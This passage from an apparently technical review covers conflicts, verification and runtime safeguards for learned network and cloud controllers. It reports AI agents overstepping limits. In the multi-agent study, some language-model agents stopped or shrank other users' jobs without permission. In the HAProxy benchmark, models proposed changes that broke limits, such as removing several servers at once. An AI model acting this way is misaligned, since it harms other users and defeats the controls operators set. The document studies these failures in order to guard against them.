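where τᵢ is the time between its instructions. If one program acts every two seconds and the other every ten, the faster one has five sixths of the influence. Programs that act equally often can cause oscillation, although a small offset in timing can let one dominate. For example, if one program's instruction always arrives 0.2 seconds before the other's in a one-second cycle, it applies for only a fifth of the time.

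The researchers measured how two programs (xApps) each behaved alone, then used a weighted combination of the results to predict their joint performance on a test network with one base station and three users. The predictions were close to the measurements for throughput but less accurate for the number of blocks the programs assigned. Large disagreements between programs did not always harm users much. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two programs' block allocations differed by 0.99, but throughput differed by only 0.34. The method assumes that each program behaves much the same alongside another as it does alone, which may not be true of a controller that keeps learning.

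### What rule-based conflict handling achieves

Belter and Głąbowski report that most conflict handling in O-RAN follows fixed rules, which block some actions or restore earlier settings after performance has fallen. A detector that Wadud and colleagues tested in 2024 identified each type of conflict without errors in about half a millisecond, but only in an artificial model with five xApps. It labels a conflict implicit when no recorded link explains the fall in performance, so its accuracy in a real network would depend on the operator's records.

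The simplest way to resolve a conflict between programs is to give one priority. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*, simulated a load balancer and a handover optimiser, which tries to prevent needless switches between cells. When the two conflicted, the system rejected the lower-priority program's decision and blocked that program for a while. Each version of the simulation ran for only 200 seconds, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

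| Measure | No conflict handling | Load balancer has priority | Handover optimiser has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' satisfaction with their data rate | 63.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Lost radio connections | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| Handovers back and forth between cells | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

Giving the load balancer priority reduced blocked calls but made the other three measures slightly worse. The operator still has to decide which outcome matters most, so a priority rule can be wrong in the same way as a badly weighted reward.

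When two controllers conflict, a compromise can work better than giving either one priority. In Wadud and colleagues' 2024 simulation, an energy saver and a handover optimiser required very different transmission powers. The researchers chose a value that met both programs' quality targets or came as close as possible. This reduced lost connections by about 17% compared with no conflict handling, and delivered more data per unit of energy than giving the energy saver priority. The method needs a good forecast of how each power setting affects performance.

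Some conflicts between controllers resolve without intervention. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a method that weighs the expected benefit of each intervention against its drawbacks. In simulations with four xApps, it intervened in 19.8% of conflicts, postponed a decision in 66.8% and left the rest alone. On average, each intervention brought 3.9 times the benefit it did when the system intervened in every conflict.

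*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) presents a later method from the same team that also accounts for uncertainty in the forecast. It deals with a conflict in which one xApp raises transmission power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy. The system predicts the weakest user's signal half a second ahead, with a margin of 3.36 decibels either way based on past errors. If the whole range is above the operator's minimum, the system allows both requests. If the whole range is below it, the system reduces or blocks the power cut. If the range includes the minimum, the system withholds the cut and waits for up to two control cycles.

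In a simulated network of 13 base stations, the signal was below the minimum at 92.8% of decisions without conflict handling, 78.5% when coverage had fixed priority, and still 58.2% with the new method. In 30 cases, even blocking every power cut did not bring the signal up to the minimum. In one run with 400 conflicts, the new method fully intervened in 280 and delayed the decision in another 101, while fixed priority intervened in all 400. The new method's statistical guarantee covers only the conflicts it allows to proceed, about 5% of the total.

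Most of these studies use written rules, simple predictors or small simulations, and none shows how to handle conflicts in a large live network. Conflicts between learned controllers may be harder to list in advance. In the 118-substation grid benchmark, for example, an agent's action could relieve one zone and overload a distant line in another.

### Many agents, one resource

Identical controllers can interfere with one another even when they share a goal and the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents each had one job and could not observe one another's choices. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. If all nine agents chose A after seeing evidence of its success, A completed six jobs and B completed none. If each agent chose A with a probability of 81%, they would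 complete 7.29 jobs on average. With coordination, they could complete eight. Similarly, if many copies of one learned policy receive the same report that a cell has little traffic, they may all send users there at once.

Agents that serve different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one language-model agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 simulated scenarios in four settings where people share limited resources. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of these settings, where the agents in a team could exchange messages.

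| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of code added, compared with the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams did even worse with the computing budget when they could not exchange messages, and Opus 5's score fell to 7%. At the clinic, however, agents that could not message each other scored 81.0% on matched runs, compared with 69.5% for those that could. Shared patient notes gave the agents another way to pass on information.

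In larger teams sharing the computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, although runs with such interference usually scored higher overall. In group bookings, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it was in that agent's working context only 47–67% of the time when the order went through. When agents had to read all messages before ordering, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when rerun without that requirement.

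These agents were language models with separate users, so the figures cannot be used to predict how trained network controllers would perform. Dividing control can also help, as it did when several trained agents shared the switching of a small simulated grid. A single controller for everything may be impractical. Brach del Prever and colleagues argue that a central program could not manage thousands of radio components in real time because there are too many combinations of states and actions.

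### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Automated processes can also clash when they follow written rules and share a single goal. The outage that AWS describes began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Software finds DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces new address plans, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them independently so that the service can survive the loss of one. The sequence went as follows, with invented plan numbers:

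1. One Enactor took plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began to update the addresses. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner kept producing plans. A second Enactor took plan 150 and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. Its earlier check was now out of date, and it did not check again.
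4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than plan 150. These included plan 100, which was now in use, so the address record became empty.

The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand, and restoring the addresses took more than two and a half hours. The wider disruption lasted over 14 hours. When DynamoDB returned, the software that manages Amazon's servers had to renew its connections with a very large number of them. The renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so engineers limited new work and restarted selected machines.

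The initial fault was in how the software applied its plans, so the outage provides no evidence on whether a learned planner would make better or worse ones. But a learned controller could apply its plans with the same software and fail the same way. A check protects an action only if the conditions it verified still hold when the action takes effect. Those conditions can change while a language model takes two seconds to answer or an engineer's approval waits ten minutes in a queue. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision so that software can detect when they no longer hold.

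Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but also allowed two of them to race. Extra copies of a learned controller would need coordination to prevent similar races. The automatic repair failed because it depended on the state that the fault had damaged, so a fallback has to work without that state. Afterwards, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race, even though it considers this automation crucial for keeping hundreds of thousands of address records up to date.

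## Can a controller be verified before it is given control?

Engineers can only partly verify a learned controller before it takes control. A mathematical proof can cover every measurement in a chosen range, but usually for only one decision at a time. Engineers can also test long sequences of decisions, though the results cover only the conditions they tried.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification of a policy proves that for every input in a stated region, the output meets a stated property. For example, a congestion controller, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, should never lower the sending rate when the link is idle. An engineer first defines "idle" as a set of input ranges, such as no lost packets and a delay close to the minimum. Software then searches those ranges for an input that would make the controller lower the rate, and either proves that none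 exists or returns an example.

Suppose the controller has one input, the queueing delay d on a scale from 0 to 1, and the link counts as idle when d is at most 0.25. The controller computes

y = max(0, 1 + 2d) − max(0, 4d) − 0.2

and lowers the rate when y is negative. On an idle link, the first term lies between 1 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2. That does not settle the matter, because the first term is lowest and the second highest at different delays. Splitting the range in half does. For delays up to 0.125, y is at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and for the rest it is at least 1.25 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.05. The controller therefore never lowers the rate on an idle link, at any of the infinitely many delays in the range.

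### whiRL and the Aurora controller

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of proof to controllers for networks and computing clusters. The paper's tool, whiRL, benefits from the small size of these controllers. Aurora, a learned congestion controller, has 48 neurons, the scheduler DeepRM has 20 and the video controller Pensieve has 384. Engineers also understand the controllers' inputs, such as delay and packet loss, so they can write down sensible properties to verify.

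Aurora failed the idle-link property because some inputs that describe excellent conditions make it lower its sending rate. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) then used an improved version of the tool to limit how large this mistake could be. They repeatedly checked whether Aurora could lower its rate by more than a given amount, and each result halved the range in which the largest possible cut could lie. Within seconds they had a proven upper limit on the cut.

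Several copies of Aurora, trained on the same data until all earned about the same reward, behaved differently on inputs outside the training data. Some could fail to slow down on a congested link only if congestion had recently varied by a factor of two or more, while for others failure depended on the absolute level of congestion. This difference did not show in the average reward.

These results apply to versions of the controllers that the software could handle. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that some of the original systems also have manual checks that override the neural network.

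### Why proofs over many steps break down

A bad decision may do little harm if the next one corrects it, so operators also need to check sequences of decisions. To check t decisions in a row, whiRL joins t copies of the neural network into one network. In the worst case, the software must check every combination of neurons being on or off, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons and 2ᵗⁿ for t copies. For Aurora's 48 neurons, that is about 10¹⁴ combinations for one decision and 10⁷² for five. An autoscaler that decides once a minute would need 60 copies to cover an hour.

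K-induction can sometimes avoid this. The software checks every possible sequence of k consecutive states, whatever came before. If no such sequence consists entirely of bad states, then no run of any length contains k bad states in a row. Amir and colleagues used k-induction to prove that Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two decisions while excellent conditions persist. That proof took a few seconds, and proving that Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five decisions under poor conditions took about four and a half hours.

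The second obstacle is that verification software needs a description of which measurements can follow which, and nobody has an exact model of the internet or of a data centre. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore use a deliberately loose description. Aurora's input is a short history of measurements, so the next input must repeat that history, shifted by one step, with one new entry that may take almost any value. A proof under this description holds for the real network because the description includes every sequence of measurements the network can produce, along with many it cannot. However, a counterexample may depend on a jump in delay that no real link would produce.

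A loose description does not link the sending rate to the resulting delay, so it is little help with questions about results, such as whether users will get enough speed. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* gives the example of Sage, a newer congestion controller. To prove anything about Sage's throughput, engineers would have to model its neural network, the way Linux spaces out packets, the queues along the route and a changing link, all over hundreds of round trips, which the paper describes as intractable.

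### Broader properties and Canopy

Later work has mostly stayed with single decisions and tried to prove more about them. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, run two copies of a policy side by side on slightly different inputs. Their tool, diffRL, can then check whether a small measurement error could cause a large change in the action, anywhere in the operating range. In symbols, the property is

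|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d for every input x in the range and every error s up to a set size

Pensieve chooses among six video qualities. Under a rule that a small error may change its choice by at most two levels, 12 of the 36 possible pairs of choices are forbidden. The tool checks each forbidden pair separately and stops after ten minutes per pair, so some results are "unknown". A proof of this kind holds however the system reached its current state. But a controller that always made the same choice would also pass, so the method can only supplement performance tests.

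Yang, Saxena and colleagues made verification part of training in *C3* (2024), a method they renamed *Canopy* in 2026. They started from Orca, a learned controller that adjusts the sending window, which is the amount of data that may be in transit at once. Orca takes the window set by a hand-written rule and multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four. In one test, the link had spare capacity and the rule gave a window above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it to below 50.

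During training, Canopy computed the range of possible outputs for a range of delays. If the window could change by −2 to +8 and the property forbids a decrease, 80% of the range is acceptable, so the verifier's score is 0.8. This score made up a quarter of the reward, and ordinary performance the rest. A plain pass or fail would give the controller little to learn from, because early in training it would nearly always fail.

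In the 2024 version, the researchers could fully prove the required response to low or high delay at 50–71% of time steps, about two to six times as often as for Orca. They could prove resistance to 5% measurement noise at 44–70% of steps, compared with under 5% for Orca. Training for the delay property also cut 95th-percentile delay by 7–78% compared with Orca, with similar link use. The remaining steps had no full proof, however, and each proof covered a range of delays but held the other measurements at their current values, so it applied only to that moment and not to every state the controller might meet.

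### Searching for avoidable failures

When a proof isn't feasible, engineers can search for conditions that make the controller fail. A search for the lowest reward mostly finds outages in which any controller would do badly. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* presents REGUARD, a method that instead searches for high regret, meaning a large gap between the controller's reward and that of the best known rule. Suppose the controller scores 2 and the best known rule scores 3 during an outage, while on a fast link with occasional packet loss they score 30 and 90. The outage gives the lower reward, but the failure on the fast link is the avoidable one, with a regret of 60 compared with 1 for the outage.

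The search is itself a reinforcement-learning program that sets the network conditions step by step, within limits the operator chooses. Its reward is the regret of the controller under test. Computing the best possible policy for every set of conditions would take too long, so REGUARD runs several established rules under the same conditions and measures regret against the best result. For Sage, the rules are BBR, Cubic and NewReno, three hand-written congestion-control algorithms.

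The researchers prove a bound on how much worse the true worst case can be:

worst possible regret ≤ regret found + ε + δ

Here ε is how far the search fell short of the largest gap it could have measured, and δ is how far the reference fell short of the best policy in its class under the worst conditions. The proof assumes that a worst case exists, that all rewards are finite, and that both shortfalls are within the stated limits. If the search finds a regret of 60, with ε = 10 and δ = 5, the worst-case regret is at most 75. But the theorem does not give the value of ε, which would be large, without anyone knowing, if the search missed a whole type of failure. The regret found is therefore solid evidence that the controller can fail at least that badly, but finding only a small regret is weak evidence that the controller is safe.

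| Controller | Task | Average gap in normal conditions | Average gap found | Share of gap removed by first set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | Congestion control | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Park | Assigning jobs to servers | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% |
| Pensieve | Video quality | 1.09 (log scale) | 4.84 (log scale) | 85.0% |

The paper's summary gives losses of 43–64% for all three controllers, although the detailed results give percentages only for Sage and Park. In one scenario, a fast link occasionally lost packets. Sage slowed sharply each time a packet was lost and achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, which kept the link nearly full.

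Some of the gap may be unavoidable in practice. Pensieve's reference chose the best video qualities for the next few chunks using future connection speeds, which no real controller knows. For Sage and Park, the reference was whichever rule turned out best in each case, but an operator would have to pick one in advance. The search was more useful for some controllers than for others. Random conditions already exposed an average gap of 40.7% in Sage, while the next-best method for Park found only 7.1%. Sage ran on a real Linux system with emulated links, and the other two ran in simulators, so these tests did not measure how often such conditions occur on live networks.

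### Why retraining did harm and rules helped

Training Sage further on the conditions where it failed recovered only part of the lost throughput and made performance worse in normal conditions. The same weights determine a controller's response to every input, so an update that makes it send faster after a loss also changes what it does when nothing is wrong. Across the retraining methods tested, the gap in normal conditions grew by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park. For Sage it grew about fifteenfold, though from a very low starting point.

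REGUARD leaves the weights alone and adds rules that correct particular decisions while the controller runs:

1. It compares the controller's actions with those of the better-performing reference, under the same conditions.
2. It labels each risky state according to whether the controller was too aggressive or too cautious. Where the evidence is unclear, it recommends no change.
3. It derives short rules that recognise these states from the controller's own measurements. The thresholds come from normal operation, such as "below the 25th percentile".
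4. When a rule applies, Sage's output moves up or down by a fixed step. For Park and Pensieve, the rules exclude some choices, and the controller takes its favourite among the rest.

Readable rules let an engineer recognise a controller's mistake and decide whether the correction makes sense. In one scenario, Park sent 97% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. One of the resulting rules marks a state as risky if the new job is small, load is uneven, slow server 1 has a backlog and fast server 9 would still be lightly loaded after taking the job.

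The first set of rules removed 79–85% of the gaps. It also reduced the small gaps in normal conditions by 19–36%, whereas retraining had enlarged them. The researchers then searched for failures in the protected controllers and derived new rules from everything found so far. After three rounds, Sage's average gap had fallen to 3.8%. The rules gave uneven protection against failures found by other search methods, removing 98.5% of the gap in one set of tests for Sage but only 22% in one for Pensieve. They add little delay, raising the share of its 10-millisecond decision time that Sage uses from 41% to about half.

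These rules resemble a shield against unsafe actions, but they come from examples of poor performance and do not guarantee that any limit will hold. They also change the controller's behaviour, so proofs and tests done without them no longer fully apply.

### Testing in a digital twin

A digital twin lets engineers try a controller on a copy of their network, starting from the network's current state. Unlike a replay of old measurements, the copy responds to the controller's actions, so engineers can see the effects of a whole sequence of decisions. They can also create failures that would be unacceptable on the live network.

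Test results depend on what the digital twin includes. Suppose the twin treats a new copy of a web service as ready at once, when a real one takes two minutes to start. A controller that adds copies only after traffic rises at nine will pass every test, then leave users waiting for two minutes each morning. If the same twin was also used for training, the controller learned to rely on instant startup, and the test cannot reveal the error. Engineers can check a twin by comparing its predictions with records of past events, but those records cover only the actions the old controller took.

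Arun, Tahmasbi Arashloo and colleagues (2021) observe in *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* that congestion-control algorithms have often behaved well in simulation and then surprised their designers on real internet paths. Belter and Głąbowski list synchronisation, data management and modelling among the practical challenges of using a digital twin of a network. If telemetry is late or missing, the twin starts each test from an outdated network state.

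### Estimating performance from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of one controller to estimate how another would have performed. Vannella and colleagues used a method for antenna tilt that gives more weight to actions the first controller rarely took. This method works tolerably for single decisions but is less reliable for sequences, because the weights for each decision are multiplied together and a few records can dominate the estimate.

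Suppose the old autoscaler sometimes acted at random, and in any minute it had a one in two chance of taking the action the new controller would take. Only one ten-minute stretch in 1,024 would match the new controller throughout. Out of 10,000 stretches, about ten would be usable, and each would count 1,024 times, so a single unusual traffic peak among them could decide the result. For a full hour, the chance of a match is about one in a billion billion.

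Logs from a fixed rule such as Kubernetes' autoscaler are even harder to use. The rule always takes the same action in the same state, so its logs contain no examples of the alternative, and weighting cannot supply them. Engineers can instead use a model that predicts outcomes, or combine the two methods by using weighted records to correct the model's errors. If the model predicts a reward of −12 for adding a copy, but the properly weighted rewards in the logs average 0.5 higher than the model predicted for them, the combined estimate is −11.5. For a single decision, this estimate is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right, but the logs still cannot correct the model for actions they don't contain.

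All these methods assume that the network will respond in future as it did when the logs were made. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that standard off-policy methods account for a change of policy, while controllers of real networks also face changes in the environment, such as new routes and new sources of traffic.

### Scoring a shadow run

Shadow running uses current measurements from the live network, so it avoids some of the errors of a twin or an old log. Engineers still have to decide what counts as a good proposal. Agreement with the existing controller is the easiest score to compute, but it can mislead. If the old autoscaler makes no change in 95% of minutes, a controller that never proposes a change will agree with it 95% of the time, even though the new controller would never add a copy for a traffic peak. Disagreements also lower the new controller's score even when it is right.

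A second score counts the proposals that would break a fixed limit, such as a minimum number of copies. This catches clear errors but not poor choices within the limits. A third compares each proposal with what happened next. Tests of the memory controller VERA did this by checking whether each job would have fitted within the proposed memory limit. The comparison works best when carrying out the proposal would have had little effect on the measurement used to judge it.

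A deeper problem with shadow testing is that the controller's proposed actions never change the network. Suppose a service has ten copies but needs only nine, and the shadow controller proposes removing one every minute for an hour. Nobody removes any, so the controller sees ten copies each time and all 60 proposals look correct. With real control, the first removal would have left nine copies, and the log contains no evidence of what the controller would have done next. It might have stopped at nine or kept removing copies until the service failed.

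In a shadow run, the new controller proposes actions while the old one stays in control, so the new controller is tested only in states that the old one creates. The run cannot reveal swings caused by the new controller reacting to late measurements of its own actions, or conflicts with other programs that respond to those actions. Engineers can simulate the effects of the proposed actions in a digital twin, but the result then depends on the twin's accuracy. A good score in a shadow run shows that the controller can read live data and propose sensible first actions, which is useful to know before a limited live trial but cannot replace one.

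### What a failure-free record shows

A controller that completes a live trial without a failure may still fail many times in later use. If the chance of failure is p for each decision, the chance of 3,000 independent decisions without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. A higher failure rate would make this result less than 5% likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. More generally, the bound after n failure-free decisions is about 3 ÷ n.

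A controller that acts every five minutes, like Google's cooling system, makes 105,120 decisions a year, so a 0.1% bound on its failure rate allows about 105 failures a year. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the trial cannot rule out 105.

| Independent decisions without a failure | Time needed at one every five minutes | 95% upper bound | Failures a year the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
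| 3,000 | 10 days | 0.1% | 105 |
| 30,000 | 3.4 months | 0.01% | 10.5 |
| 315,000 | 3 years | 0.001% | 1 |

It takes about three years of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a controller fails no more than once a year, however often it makes decisions. That failure rate would still be far too high if a single mistake could black out a city.

Real decisions provide even less evidence because they are not independent. The temperature and load at 12:05 are nearly the same as at 12:00, so if the controller handled one well, it will probably handle the other. If conditions change meaningfully only once an hour, the 3,000 decisions amount to 250 separate tests, and the bound rises to 1.2% of hours. That still allows about 105 failures a year, but each is now a bad hour with up to twelve bad decisions in a row. The calculation also covers only conditions like those in the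 trial, and ten days in June include no winter storms. Running the controller at 100 sites at once produces decisions faster, but the sites may share the same weather, software update or surge in demand.

The count of failure-free decisions has to start again after each retraining, because new weights make a new policy, which may fail where the old one succeeded, as Sage's retraining showed. A controller that decides every five minutes and is retrained weekly makes at most 2,016 decisions per version, so even with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate never falls below about 0.15%, or 156 failures a year. Microsoft retrains Deoxys weekly, and in its production test the system handled about 47 server failures a week, so even a week without a wrong decision would leave an upper bound of roughly 6%.

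Some of a controller's operating record could still count after retraining if engineers knew where the new version behaves differently. Zangooei and colleagues note that their method can compare two policies, for example to find inputs on which a learned controller and a safe baseline disagree. The same check could show that a retrained controller stays within a set distance of its predecessor over part of the operating range. Past results would remain relevant there, although small differences can add up over many decisions. The new version would need testing from the beginning in the rest of the range, where retraining changed its behaviour most.

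## What limits the harm when a running controller errs?

Tests and proofs before deployment cannot rule out every mistake, so operators also need protections that work while a controller runs. These can block an action, confine its effects to part of the network, or limit and reverse the damage afterwards. The table gives examples for the web service.

| When it acts | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
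| Before | Forbidden action | Never run fewer than five copies |
| Before | Rate limit | Remove at most one copy a minute |
| Before | Confidence threshold | Make no change if the controller's estimate is too uncertain |
| Before | Shield | Replace a removal that would probably overload the service |
| During | Staged rollout | Let the new controller run one data centre out of twenty |
| After | Monitoring and rollback | Restore the previous number of copies if over 5% of requests are late |
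| After | Fallback | Hand control to the Kubernetes autoscaler |
| After | Lower autonomy | Require an engineer's approval for every removal |

Google's cooling system, Microsoft's Deoxys and REGUARD all use at least one of these.

### Limits on each action

A rate limit gives a monitor time to react to a controller's bad choices, though it does not improve those choices. Suppose ten copies of a service run at 60% processor use and a faulty controller keeps removing them. If the limit is one removal per minute, the monitor has four minutes to intervene before the remaining copies reach 100%. Without the limit, the controller could cause an overload in a single step.

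*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) describes limits on how language models could adjust a load balancer, which shares requests among servers. A model could change a server's weight by at most 50 per step and take only one server out of service per cycle. The models proposed changes that broke a limit in 1.63% of steps. In 62 steps, a model tried to remove two or three servers at once. The best large models never broke a limit, but neither did a small model that did almost nothing, so staying within the limits does not show that a controller works well.

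Limits on timing can also keep several controllers from undoing one another's changes. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested this on a 5G system with one cell and simulated radio signals. One rule-based program enlarged the capacity reserved for delay-sensitive traffic, while another cut the total when capacity seemed idle. The researchers added an arbiter called AURA, which accepts a change only if the result respects the capacity limits, the change is large enough to matter, and nothing has altered the same setting in the last eight seconds. They chose eight seconds because an action took about seven to show up in the measurements.

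Other traffic fell below its target speed in 40% of measurements without the arbiter and in 0.3% with it. But the delay-sensitive traffic missed its target in 93% of measurements with the arbiter, compared with 85% without it and 83% with a fixed allocation. Delays were noisy in every version, and the researchers could not fully explain the increase. Of the 548 proposals that AURA rejected, 537 broke the capacity limit and only 11 came too soon, so the capacity check, which was the simplest, seems to have provided most of the protection.

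### Shields

A shield examines each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the formal version, in which software uses a model of the system and a safety requirement to compute the risk that each action in each state leads to a violation. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. In a small simulated world with slippery ground beside lava, shielded agents caused few violations during training. An unshielded agent learned to score reasonably well but kept causing violations.

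Operators seldom have an exact model of a mobile network. At Ericsson, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, therefore defined safety by comparison. In their design, a safe action performs at least as well as a baseline whose performance the operator already accepts. One version of the shield works as follows:

1. The learning agent and one or more baselines each propose how to adjust a cell's antenna.
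2. A neural network trained on past changes predicts the cell's coverage, capacity and signal quality after each proposal.
3. The shield carries out the proposal with the best prediction.
4. The agent receives the result along with the action actually taken, so it keeps learning even when the shield rejects its choice.

The simulation covered 21 cells and 2,000 users. Unshielded agents began with much worse coverage than the baseline because they were still exploring. Shielded agents stayed close to the baseline from the start and did slightly better on coverage. When given two baselines, one weaker than the other, the shield could still select the better proposals.

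The predictor had learned from the same simulator, which probably helped, although the researchers report that one trained on data from a real network did about as well. The predictor also looks only one step ahead, so it could approve a series of small changes that together cause harm.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) presents, for mobile networks, an alternative to long training in a simulator. The method tries settings online, gradually exploring the range it estimates to be safe while searching for the best setting. It also shares data between similar settings and areas to reduce the number of trials.

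### Staged rollout

A shield cannot catch a mistake that its own predictions miss. Operators can limit the damage from such mistakes by first giving the controller only a small part of the network. Suppose a new controller causes an outage in one cell in 500 each day, or about two outages a day across 1,000 cells. A one-day trial in ten cells would have only a 2% chance of revealing the fault. A one-week trial in 100 cells would have a 75% chance, but would cause 1.4 outages on average. A small first stage therefore protects well against frequent faults but is a poor test for rare ones. Some faults appear only at scale, such as when many copies of one policy crowd the same cell.

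Ericsson's researchers also tested a gradual handover over time. At each step, the system takes the baseline's action with probability k and the agent's otherwise. The value of k starts near 1 and falls by 0.1 whenever the average reward over the last two training episodes at least matches that of the two before. In the simulation, this avoided the agent's poor early period and later let the agent overtake the baseline. But the system never checks the agent's actions, which make up half of the total at k = 0.5. It also never raises k, so an agent that got worse after the handover would stay in charge.

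### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

A fallback helps only if it takes over in time. The Simplex architecture makes this requirement precise by combining a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler trusted controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) calls this the leading way to admit learned controllers into safety-relevant network control.

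Suppose demand for the web service can grow each minute by up to the amount one copy can handle, and a new copy takes two minutes to start. If the fallback takes over with two spare copies, demand may use up both before new ones arrive, but no requests have to wait. If it takes over with only one, the state is safe because the service still works, but it is not recoverable because the service may run short before any new copy is ready, whatever the fallback does.

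In symbols, let S be the set of safe states. The recoverable set R is

R = {x : if the fallback takes over at x, every possible later state is in S}

The learned controller may take action a in state x only if

F(x, a) ⊆ R

where F(x, a) contains every state the system could reach before the next check. If that condition fails, the decision module hands control to the fallback.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common shortcut of shrinking R by the largest change possible between checks. In the example, R requires at least two spare copies. If the module checks once a minute, the learned controller could remove one copy between checks while demand grows enough to need another, so the module must switch when fewer than four copies are spare.

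According to Al-Eryani, a common error is to confuse the safe set with the recoverable set. A monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe set reacts too late. The fallback must also be able to make larger changes than the controller it replaces. If it could add only one copy a minute while demand grew by one copy's worth a minute, the spare capacity would never return.

The module also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller, or it may switch back and forth near the threshold. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time, long enough for the system to settle under the trusted controller.

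### Why the recoverable set is hard to compute

To find R exactly, engineers have to consider every state and every disturbance that could follow. Even with only ten load levels per cell, a network of 21 cells has 10²¹ states. The calculation also needs a model of how load moves between cells, how equipment fails and what other controllers do. An approximation of R that is too large is dangerous, and one that is too small triggers the fallback needlessly.

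The problem is difficult even for a robot whose state is two numbers, its distance from a path and its heading error. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that standard stability proofs give safe regions that are too small. Methods that track all reachable states can cover more, but their errors accumulate and they usually take too long to run live. The researchers did the heavy computation in advance and stored results for different conditions, so each live decision on the robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most.

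For larger systems, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes a separate switching rule for each component, based on assumptions about its surroundings. One assumption might be that a cell's neighbours never send it more than a stated load. Separate rules make each calculation smaller, but the guarantee depends on every neighbour keeping to its limit.

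### SOL: separate safeguards on each server

Engineers can still guard against particular kinds of fault without a recoverable set. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework from Stanford University and Microsoft Research for learned controllers that run on individual cloud servers. The framework splits each controller into a model, which learns and predicts, and an actuator, which changes the server's settings. The two run in separate loops, so the actuator can still take a safe action when the model is slow or broken.

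Developers must write a safeguard for each part. The data check discards impossible readings before the model learns from them. The model check measures whether recent predictions have been good enough. If they haven't, it uses a cautious default in place of the model's predictions, while the model keeps learning so that it can recover. The actuator check measures the effect on the server, independently of the model. For a controller that lends out idle processor cores, it measures how long customers' programs wait for a core and returns all the cores if the wait is too long. Another function, CleanUp, stops the controller and restores the server to a clean state. Engineers can run it at any time without knowing how the controller works.

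The researchers built three controllers and introduced faults. One controller used Q-learning to decide when to run processors above their normal speed, and another moved rarely used data to slower memory.

| Controller | Fault or difficulty | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 5% of readings out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Processor speed | Model always picks the top speed, on a job that cannot use it | 268% more power | 18% more power |
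| Processor speed | Prediction 30 seconds late as a job ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Memory | Program whose memory use keeps changing | Met its target 66% of the time | Met its target 90% of the time |

The memory test shows why one safeguard is not enough. The actuator check responds only after performance has suffered, and it once took several minutes to correct a problem on its own. The model check prevented that problem by rejecting the bad predictions first.

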